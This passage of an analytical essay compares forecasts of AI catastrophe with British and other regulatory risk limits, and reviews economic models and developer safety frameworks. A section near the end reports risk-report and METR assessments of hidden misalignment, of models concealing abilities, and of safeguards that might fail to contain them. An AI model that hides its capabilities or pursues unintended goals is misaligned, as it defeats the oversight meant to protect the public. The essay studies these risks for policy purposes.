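These estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. In the institute's project on disagreement, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics', so dividing a concerned person's estimate by 100 gives something close to a sceptic's. Grace and colleagues cite research in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk varied by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

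Most of the verdicts that depend on HSE's ceiling would change if the estimates were lowered. The panel's forecast for rapid progress exceeds the ceiling by only 40% at the minimum toll, so cutting it by a third would bring it into the tolerable band. Even if a third of humanity died on average, dividing the forecast by five would be enough. But Hubinger's estimate, even divided by 100, is about 1.05 in 10,000 per year, just above the ceiling.

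After a hundredfold cut, whether the forecasts exceed HSE's floor depends on the scenario and the death toll. The rapid forecast is 1.4 times the floor even if a catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity. The overall forecast is just below the floor at that toll, but about twice the floor if a catastrophe kills between a quarter and a third of humanity on average. The slow forecast is below the floor in both cases, by a factor of nearly four at the minimum toll but only slightly at the higher tolls. A sceptic who accepts the panel's definition of catastrophe but thinks its overall forecast is 100 times too high should therefore regard the risk as close to the level where British regulators normally stop asking for improvements. That forecast would have to be more than 200 times too high for the risk to be clearly below the floor at the higher tolls.

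The American cancer standard is stricter. After the cut, all three panel forecasts still exceed it, by factors of about 19, 48 and 99, but the superforecasters' extinction forecast for 2030 does not.

The cut brings every panel forecast below two of the limits on events, the US core-damage target and HSE's 50-death limit. It also brings all of them below the Australian limit for dams except the rapid forecast, which is still 1.4 times that limit. All five estimates, including the superforecasters' one in a million, still exceed Hong Kong's limit and the extended British line. These last two results are the least sensitive to errors in the forecasts, but they depend most on the choice of limit.

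The ALARP duty would still apply to a risk in the tolerable band or below the floor. The panel's overall forecast implies an average of at least 570,000 deaths a year from AI, so a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth £57 billion a year at HSE's 2001 value for preventing a death. If the forecast is 100 times too high, the same measure would still be worth £570 million a year.

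## Objections to judging AI forecasts by these limits

Critics can object to the comparison on three grounds. AI forecasts are opinions, whereas engineers calculate how often accidents will happen. Most limits on large accidents apply to a single site, but the forecasts cover the whole world. AI could also bring far larger benefits than a chemical plant, which might justify more risk.

### Opinions and calculations

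In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. But no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. The second is to use a theory of how the event comes about. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen, because the process is purely physical. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, which a sceptic might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

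Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only one question in 100, and even there their scores hardly differ. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

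Critics also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One scoring rule infinitely penalizes anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a rough idea of the risk has a reason to pick the high end of the range. Estimates also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

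OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarizes a discussion of the same problem by experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries at an international AI summit. One part of the summary is headed "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that advanced AI systems are new, keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss numerical limits. Farmer proposed his sloping limit in 1967, twelve years before the accident at Three Mile Island. But nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves, while AI has no parts with known failure rates.

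### How much judgement engineering figures contain

Engineering figures also depend partly on opinion. HSE wrote in 1992 that it would be wrong to call its estimates of nuclear accidents precise, because engineers had to use judgement to fill many gaps in the data. In 1988 it had calculated that the chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor was about 1 in a million per year. After allowing for human error and other things it could not quantify, it concluded that the true figure was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. It described some of the disaster frequencies it published as "no more than a complex set of expert judgements".

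Reactor risk estimates and AI forecasts therefore both rely on judgement, but AI forecasts rely on it far more. Judgement might raise HSE's reactor figure by up to ten times, whereas an AI forecast is almost all judgement, and well-informed people's forecasts differ by a factor of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat the expert panel's 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 like a pump's failure rate.

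Regulators also tend to choose cautious risk estimates. HSE generally used numbers on the high side, and O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, describes its planning assessments as cautious best estimates. The AI figures in the comparison are mostly medians, so half of the forecasters gave higher numbers. A regulator who treated AI like a chemical site would probably start from a figure above the median. Using medians therefore offsets some of the upward bias that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, though nobody can say how much.

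The Forecasting Research Institute checked the 2022 tournament's 169 participants on 38 short-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate and did much better than educated members of the public, but both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

This result weakens one argument for preferring the lowest estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that anyone who used these forecasts at all should rely on the superforecasters, since past research had found them better than subject experts, but they were no better on the short-term questions. Still, 38 questions are far too few to show whether anyone exaggerates very small risks. The underestimates of AI progress suggest that dangerous systems may arrive sooner than the forecasters expected, but not how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe.

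Analysts could make the forecasts more like engineering estimates by breaking them into steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the fault trees and event trees that nuclear analysts use. An analyst would set out each path from a hazard to a harm, ask experts to estimate every step, and test how accurate those experts usually are. AI companies mostly measure what their models can do, which is only one input to such a calculation. The result would still depend heavily on opinion, because developers train AI systems instead of designing each part, and cannot fully explain how the systems work. But critics could dispute a particular step instead of a single number.

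### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, because they think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore examine why forecasts might be too high, but not why they might be too low. Placing the burden of proof this way is a reasonable starting point for most new products.

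Nuclear licensing starts from the opposite position, and the company has to make the case for safety. In Britain, a company may not begin to build a reactor until inspectors are satisfied that the design is safe and grant a licence. It also needs consent for the main steps in construction and operation, and each time it restarts a reactor after a periodic inspection. To run an old reactor beyond an agreed period, the owner must review it against modern standards and justify keeping it open. Inspectors do not assume that a reactor meets a standard if the owner cannot show that it does.

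HSE capped the reliability that anyone could claim for safety software at one failure in 10,000 uses, because nobody could demonstrate anything better. A program may have been far more reliable than that, but its owner could not claim so, and HSE insisted on a simpler back-up system without software. If AI were regulated in the same way, ignorance would not lower the assessed risk, and a developer who called the probabilities unknowable would give the regulator a reason to withhold the licence.

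Whether AI should face this kind of system is a political choice that the limits cannot settle. Governments license reactors because an accident could kill many people who never agreed to the risk, and a similar argument applies to AI if a catastrophe is a serious possibility. A critic can reply that this argument takes for granted the serious risk that the forecasts were supposed to prove. But licensing could begin with inspections, which take less evidence to justify than a ban.

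Being unsure which forecast to believe does not make the risk small. A regulator who gave equal odds to a 5% chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance would have to use the average, about 2.5%. To reach a figure near one in a million, the regulator would need to be almost certain that the 5% forecast was wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably not that certain. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which would make an optimist's figure about 0.015%. They give no period, but a 0.015% chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 2 in a million per year, or twice HSE's floor.

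### One site and a worldwide industry

Britain had about 1,400 major chemical sites in 2009, according to O'Donnell. If every one of them were exactly at HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident with 50 or more deaths, the total would be:

1,400 × 1/5,000 = 0.28 accidents per year

That is one every three to four years in one country. The actual frequency was much lower because, by HSE's estimate, only about 50 of the sites exceeded the limit, and most were presumably well below it.

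Allowing AI the same total would remove most of the case against it based on smaller accidents. The median expert forecasts an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage about once every 25 years. That rate is about 200 times the limit for one site, but only a seventh of the total. HSE reported in 1992 that chemical accidents killed 100 or more people about once every four years worldwide, which is worse than the forecast for AI. A government that accepts the chemical industry could hardly object to AI because of one such disaster every 25 years.

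For a catastrophe, the same allowance makes almost no difference. The table's second row uses the extended British line.

| Event | Yearly limit, one site | Yearly limit, 1,400 sites | Experts' overall forecast, per year | Forecast against the larger limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 3.6 | 1 in 25 | 7× under |
| 830 million or more deaths | 1 in 83 billion | 1 in 59 million | 1 in 1,450 | 41,000× over |

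The AI industry would need the combined allowance of about 57 million chemical sites for the forecast of catastrophe to fall within the limit. Even the superforecasters' one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2030 is about 70 times the combined allowance for 1,400 sites.

A critic could refuse to extend the line to higher death tolls and instead apply the 50-death limit to a catastrophe, as to any other accident with more than 50 deaths. The larger allowance would then permit a catastrophe every three to four years. Nobody would accept that, so any usable limit for the whole industry has to tighten as the death toll rises. The dispute is then about how fast it should tighten, and the number of sites matters much less.

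An individual limit should be compared with the total risk from all AI developers, because any one of them might endanger everyone. A separate limit for each chemical works still protects someone who lives beside one, because that person is in danger from only one or two of the 1,400 sites. But if ten AI developers each imposed a risk at HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year, everyone would face a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, which is the ceiling for workers in the most dangerous jobs.

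If a regulator did give each of ten developers a separate allowance, the panel's forecast for rapid progress would be about a seventh of the ceiling instead of 1.4 times it. It would still be 14 times the floor, so the developers would have to keep reducing the risk.

National limits also leave out dangers from abroad. HSE said it could not include French reactors in its calculations, although an accident at some of them could affect southern England. This gap would be much larger for AI, because a country that kept its own developers within a limit would still be exposed to the risks from developers in other countries.

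### Jones's model of growth and extinction

HSE's ceiling on risk normally applies however large an activity's benefits are. This rule is easier to accept for a chemical plant than for a technology that might make everyone rich and cure most diseases. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept for such gains. An economics journal published the paper in 2024.

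In the simpler of his two models, a society chooses how many years, *T*, to run an AI that speeds up economic growth. Each year consumption grows at a rate *g*, and there is a risk *δ* that everyone dies:

consumption per person = *c*₀ × e^(*gT*)

chance of survival = e^(−*δT*)

The society should stop when the growth from another year is no longer worth the risk. Jones shows that this happens when:

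*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6.

Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the normal American rate. With an extinction risk of 2% a year, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so the society should not run the AI. With a risk of 1% a year, *g*/*δ* is 10, and the society should run it until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Jones chose the two risks only as illustrations and calls them "completely made up".

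How long the society should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard formula for the wellbeing that a person gets from consuming *c*:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

A higher *γ* means the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption grows. When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + ln *c*, and wellbeing rises without limit as consumption grows. When *γ* is above 1, wellbeing can never exceed *ū*, however rich people become.

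If *γ* is 2 and today's American consumption counts as 1, the value of a year of life is *ūc* − 1. It is 6 today, so *ū* must be 7. The society should stop when:

7*c* − 1 = 10, so *c* ≈ 1.57

Consumption reaches that level after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. When *γ* is 1, the society should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times today's level. The total risk is then 33%.

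The second model treats the danger as a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI, and it allows for longer lives. Adopting AI is worthwhile if the risk is below:

cut-off risk = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Welfare is the wellbeing of everyone alive, added up over all future years, with later years counting for less. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity.

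| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Fastest (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. For *γ* = 2 with no change in the death rate, Jones's formula gives:

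1/(1 + 6) × 1/(1 + 0.02/0.02) = 1/7 × 1/2 ≈ 7.1%

The first fraction is small because people who already value a year of life at six years' consumption gain little from more wealth. The second halves the result because they would have become richer anyway. Longer lives make much more difference than wealth because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not lose value in this model.

Jones counts the death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance of extinction, so his cut-offs can be applied to the expert panel's forecast for rapid progress. The forecast gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, which equals an extinction risk of about 3.3% if a catastrophe kills a third of humanity on average. By those cut-offs, the risk is worth taking for 10% growth if *γ* is 2, but not if it is 3. If AI also halved the death rate, the risk would be worth taking at either value.

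HSE's ceiling corresponds to an extinction risk of about 0.7% by 2100, which is lower than every cut-off in the table. So on assumptions economists commonly use, a society could reasonably accept more risk from AI than HSE normally lets one plant impose, which makes the objection from benefits a serious one.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher figures by considering only people now alive and how long they will live. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously.

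His first calculation supposes that people have 40 more years to live on average. A superintelligence that worked as intended could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Launching superintelligence is worthwhile on this measure if the risk of catastrophe is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Both figures are break-even points for a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then asks whether waiting would be better.

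*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but that people keep dying in the meantime. The table gives some of the best delays under this model. The first figure in each cell counts all future years of life equally, and the second gives each year 3% less weight than the year before.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
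| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None / none | None / none | None / 29 years |
| 10% | None / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years |
| 50% | 7 months / 7.5 months | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years |

The delays are short because the benefit of waiting is soon outweighed by the deaths that occur in the meantime. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. In the model, 2.5% of people also die in that year, so the gain and the loss cancel out. If the initial risk is 5%, waiting a year improves the chance of success by only about 0.5%, which is less than the loss from deaths.

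Bostrom's model overstates how many people die each year. To get an average of 40 years of remaining life, he assumes that everyone has the same 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. At that rate, the first year of waiting in the 20% example would gain more than three times as much as it lost, and the best delay would be several years instead of eight months.

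Bostrom's more detailed models favour developing the technology quickly and then pausing before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system. The pause usually lasts months or a few years. His argument therefore does not support launching a system as soon as it is ready, and it depends on someone being able to enforce the pause.

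### Consent and the distribution of risk

The surgery comparison leaves out that a patient can refuse the operation, while nobody can opt out of a catastrophe caused by someone else's AI. HSE gave the same reason for protecting the public more strictly than workers, who know about the risks of their job and have some choice about taking them. If consent matters, the risk that some people would willingly take for a longer life is a poor guide to the risk a company may impose on everyone.

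Consent cannot mean that every person must agree, because then no country could build a dam. HSE accepted that when society regulates a risk, the individuals who bear it no longer make the decision themselves, and it thought such questions should be settled through public debate, elected representatives and the courts. Delaying AI would also affect people who have not agreed to the delay, including some old or seriously ill people who would accept a large risk for a chance of a cure. The requirement of consent therefore does not show whether the risk from AI is too high, but it does mean that a developer cannot settle the matter by deciding that the benefits are worth it.

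Both models also show why one group should not decide for the rest. In Jones's first model, with *γ* at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice as much. At an extinction risk of 2% a year, the poorer person would want to run the AI for a while, but the richer person would refuse even at 1%. Bostrom likewise expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable do.

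That is an argument for giving poorer people a say, but it assumes they will share in the gains. Jones's model gives everyone the same growth in consumption. HSE used the example of a dam, which endangers the people living nearby while many of those who benefit live further away. AI could kill people everywhere if it failed, but its profits might go mostly to the owners of a few companies. For anyone who gains little, the risk worth taking is far lower than the averages in either model.

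### Slower benefits and people not yet born

A benefit justifies a risk only if people cannot get the same benefit more safely. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until AI is safer, and that his cut-offs would then apply to the remaining risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to its model, and in a 2025 correction, pausing was the best choice in some cases. If a society could get most of AI's benefits 20 years later at a tenth of the risk, it would have to justify the extra risk of not waiting by what it gained in those 20 years, not by everything AI might ever provide.

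Medicine is the most important case, because longer lives account for most of the risk that Jones's model allows when *γ* is 2 or 3. If less dangerous AI or ordinary research could halve the death rate, the cut-offs would fall from 26–30% to roughly the 2–7% in the table for wealth alone. Bostrom similarly thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence if people became confident that a treatment would slow ageing by 90% within five years, since most people alive today could still expect to benefit. But if no such treatment is likely without superintelligence, a long delay would mean many more deaths.

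Bostrom sets aside the interests of future generations in these calculations, whereas British nuclear policy took them into account. HSE wrote that from the start of civil nuclear power, the aim had been to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people at the time. It also said that regulators considered it inappropriate to give harm to health less weight just because it would happen later.

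In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls when future years count for more. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when *γ* is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when *γ* is 3. The last figure is close to the 0.7% implied by HSE's ceiling. As the weight on the future rises further, the acceptable risk approaches zero, because no finite gain is worth risking an endless future.

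Counting future people does not always favour caution. If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses, and the cut-off rises to about 91%. This is partly because the model keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births, in which doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

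But both results assume that people must take the risk now or never have longer lives. If they can wait, a 50-year delay would deprive only a few generations of the benefits, while extinction would prevent every later generation from living at all. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction.

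## Risk limits proposed and used for AI

AI developers already set limits when they decide whether to train or release a model, but most of these limits concern what the model can do, not how many people it might kill. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, as the limits for chemical sites and reactors do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two and gives the example of a risk threshold under which an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

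Developers rely on capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities more easily than they can estimate its risk. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A capability threshold is therefore a stand-in, like a core-damage target for reactors. The EU's AI Act uses an even rougher stand-in, training computation, and applies extra rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use computation only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer examination.

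### From a harm limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A regulator or developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a fictional example of AI risk limits. The harm limit is a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. The capability limit is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tests. Once a model reaches that score, the developer must protect it from theft at level 3 of a published security scale.

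They do not give the steps in between, but invented figures can show how the calculation would work. Suppose that ten criminal groups a year try to steal the model and each has a 5% chance of success. A stolen model gives a group a chance *p* of carrying out a $500 million attack. The expected number of such attacks must not exceed 0.01 a year:

10 × 0.05 × *p* ≤ 0.01, so *p* ≤ 0.02

Experts then judge how much hacking skill a model needs to give a group a 2% chance. If they settle on a Cybench score of 60%, that score becomes the capability threshold. A developer that wants to exceed it has to make the model harder to steal. If level 3 security cuts each group's chance of stealing the model to 0.5%, *p* can rise to 20%, which allows a more capable model. If 100 groups tried to steal the model instead of ten, the permitted *p* would fall to a tenth, and the capability threshold would have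 to fall too, even if the model stayed the same.

The method becomes harder to use as the harm limit gets stricter. To meet HSE's 50-death limit of 1 in 5,000 per year, with the original ten groups and 5% chance of theft, the experts would have to find the level of ability at which a stolen model gives a group a 1 in 2,500 chance of killing 50 people. If the British line were extended to the deaths of a tenth of humanity, that chance would be about 1 in 40 billion. No test could identify that level of ability, so the only workable threshold would be no ability to cause such a catastrophe at all.

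Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They still see advantages in setting thresholds. A company that sets its limit before testing cannot decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. If it uses the same unit for every danger, it can also see whether it is being stricter about hacking than about biological weapons for no good reason.

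A drawback is that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to divide each one among several assessors, so that no assessor controls the final figure. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge only the chance that terrorists acquire a pathogen, and another only the chance that they manage to release it.

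### Total risk or added risk

When AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the risk that AI adds. Measuring that added risk requires a baseline, and it is often unclear what to compare the new model with. If each model need only be about as safe as its competitors, total risk can keep rising without any company breaking its own rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that such an increase could go unnoticed, a "boiling frog" effect.

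A limit also has to match the range of dangers it covers. According to Koessler and colleagues, US regulators once set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. AI companies tend to judge each danger separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find that the companies often do not explain how to add up the risks. A model could therefore pass the test for each danger and still pose too much risk overall.

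### Which proposals commit to numbers

Stuart Russell is unusual in naming a figure for extinction risk, a limit of 1 in 100 million per year. Campos and colleagues use numbers only as illustrations, including the $500 million example and a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the real limits. Until then, they want each developer to publish its own limit and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A developer following this advice would have to explain why it accepted a higher risk than HSE allows a chemical plant.

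Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend thresholds for eight kinds of danger in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, but leave the key quantities blank. One example is AI that speeds up AI research by "y%" and raises the likelihood of losing control by "z%". Their threshold for weapons of mass destruction is a model "substantially more useful" than existing sources to someone planning an attack. They advise erring on the side of safety. For example, a developer that intends to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, might stop halfway to the ability of a human expert, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. They also hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, which is slightly stricter than HSE's rule for risks above its ceiling.

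*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how risk limits for AI should be designed. Researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI ran the survey jointly. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
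| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should reduce risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |

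The first three answers amount to support for the British scheme of a floor, a ceiling and ALARP in between. The survey had no question about where the floor and ceiling should be. Participants mildly supported basing risk thresholds on those of other industries (0.61), but agreed slightly more strongly that such thresholds might not suit AI (0.82). They were neutral about basing thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday life, as HSE did for its floor. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may overstate support for them.

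Ziosi and colleagues propose no numbers either. In April 2026 they still considered how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms an open problem in the field.

### Who should choose the limit

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic bodies, namely how much risk to accept. They rely on Chauncey Starr's view that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to decide whether to accept them. They argue that because governments have not set limits for AI, the people who gain from selling it decide how much danger the public will bear. They worry mainly about military AI, which they want to meet the standards that already apply to other safety-critical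 systems. They regard existential risk from AI as speculative, so they might not welcome a limit based on forecasts of catastrophe.

The charge is partly right, because every release accepts some risk, and where no public limit exists, the developer chooses how much. But experts and companies also played a large part in setting the older limits. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, the same as HSE's later ceiling for the public. The US core-damage target also began with an expert committee and an industry group, though a public commission then adopted it and had to defend it.

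In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, replied that reliable estimates of AI risk do not yet exist. Most independent experts seem to agree, since participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues gave the lack of reliable methods an average rating of 1.23 as an obstacle to risk thresholds. This is a good reason not to make permission to release a model depend automatically on a disputed estimate. But it does not justify leaving a company's limit unstated, because the company can choose a limit before anyone can measure the risk well. A company that releases a model because it considers the danger low has also made an estimate, even if it gives no number.

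### What developers' frameworks commit to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of the twelve AI companies that had published one. These documents explain how a company will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers used 65 criteria drawn from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

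The companies did worse on stating how much risk they would accept. Meta scored 22% on this, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. None of the 12 combined a severity of harm with a probability. xAI named a harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On an F-N graph, both companies have in effect chosen a number of deaths without the frequency they would tolerate.

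Some frameworks also allowed a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor was less careful. Anthropic said in its framework that it might lower its requirements if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. HSE would not accept that argument from a chemical plant whose risk was above the ceiling.

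The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their actions, and awarding them involved judgement. The evaluators worked at SaferAI, which had made the proposal they used as a standard and had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. But the absence of any stated probability does not depend on how the evaluators weighted the criteria.

### What Anthropic meant by "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the risk from its models in words. Anthropic supports its assessment of misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, with eight claims. It considers its models unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, and it rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It thinks undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If it did exist, Anthropic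 considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

None of the eight claims is worded as a probability, and the words could stand for very different ones. Suppose that "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards would fail to contain is then:

0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 1 in 250

If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000 instead, the result is 1 in 25,000. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower in both cases, because a misaligned model might not attempt one or might not be capable of it. Both results fit the same wording, but if they were yearly chances of extinction, the first would be 40 times HSE's ceiling for the public and the second would be below it.

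Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited abilities, the next model could make the assessment out of date.

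In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research had been low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, though it is useful only if the developer recognises it in time.

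Since its previous risk report, Anthropic had also updated its capability thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be sensible as knowledge improves, but without a fixed limit on harm to compare them with, outsiders cannot easily tell whether they improve the thresholds or loosen them.

### What the law requires

The main rules that refer to these frameworks, the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB-53, set no yearly limit on the probability of mass death. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code requires them to apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the chance that a model improves after its assessment, that the tests miss some of its abilities, or that users get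 round the safeguards.

The Code lets developers express their estimates as numbers, ranges or words. A company can report a 1–2% chance of a given amount of damage, or call the risk "moderate". This makes the safety margin hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether an estimate is ten times lower than a numerical limit, but not how far "moderate" is below "critical". Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies often leave out the margin.

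California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. The state therefore enforces whatever limit the company has written. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than a promise to keep it below a stated figure, so the law gives developers a reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

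Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of these powers is a limit on the yearly probability of mass death, so officials would still have to decide how much danger was enough to block a model.

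## Whether a risk below a regulatory floor may be ignored

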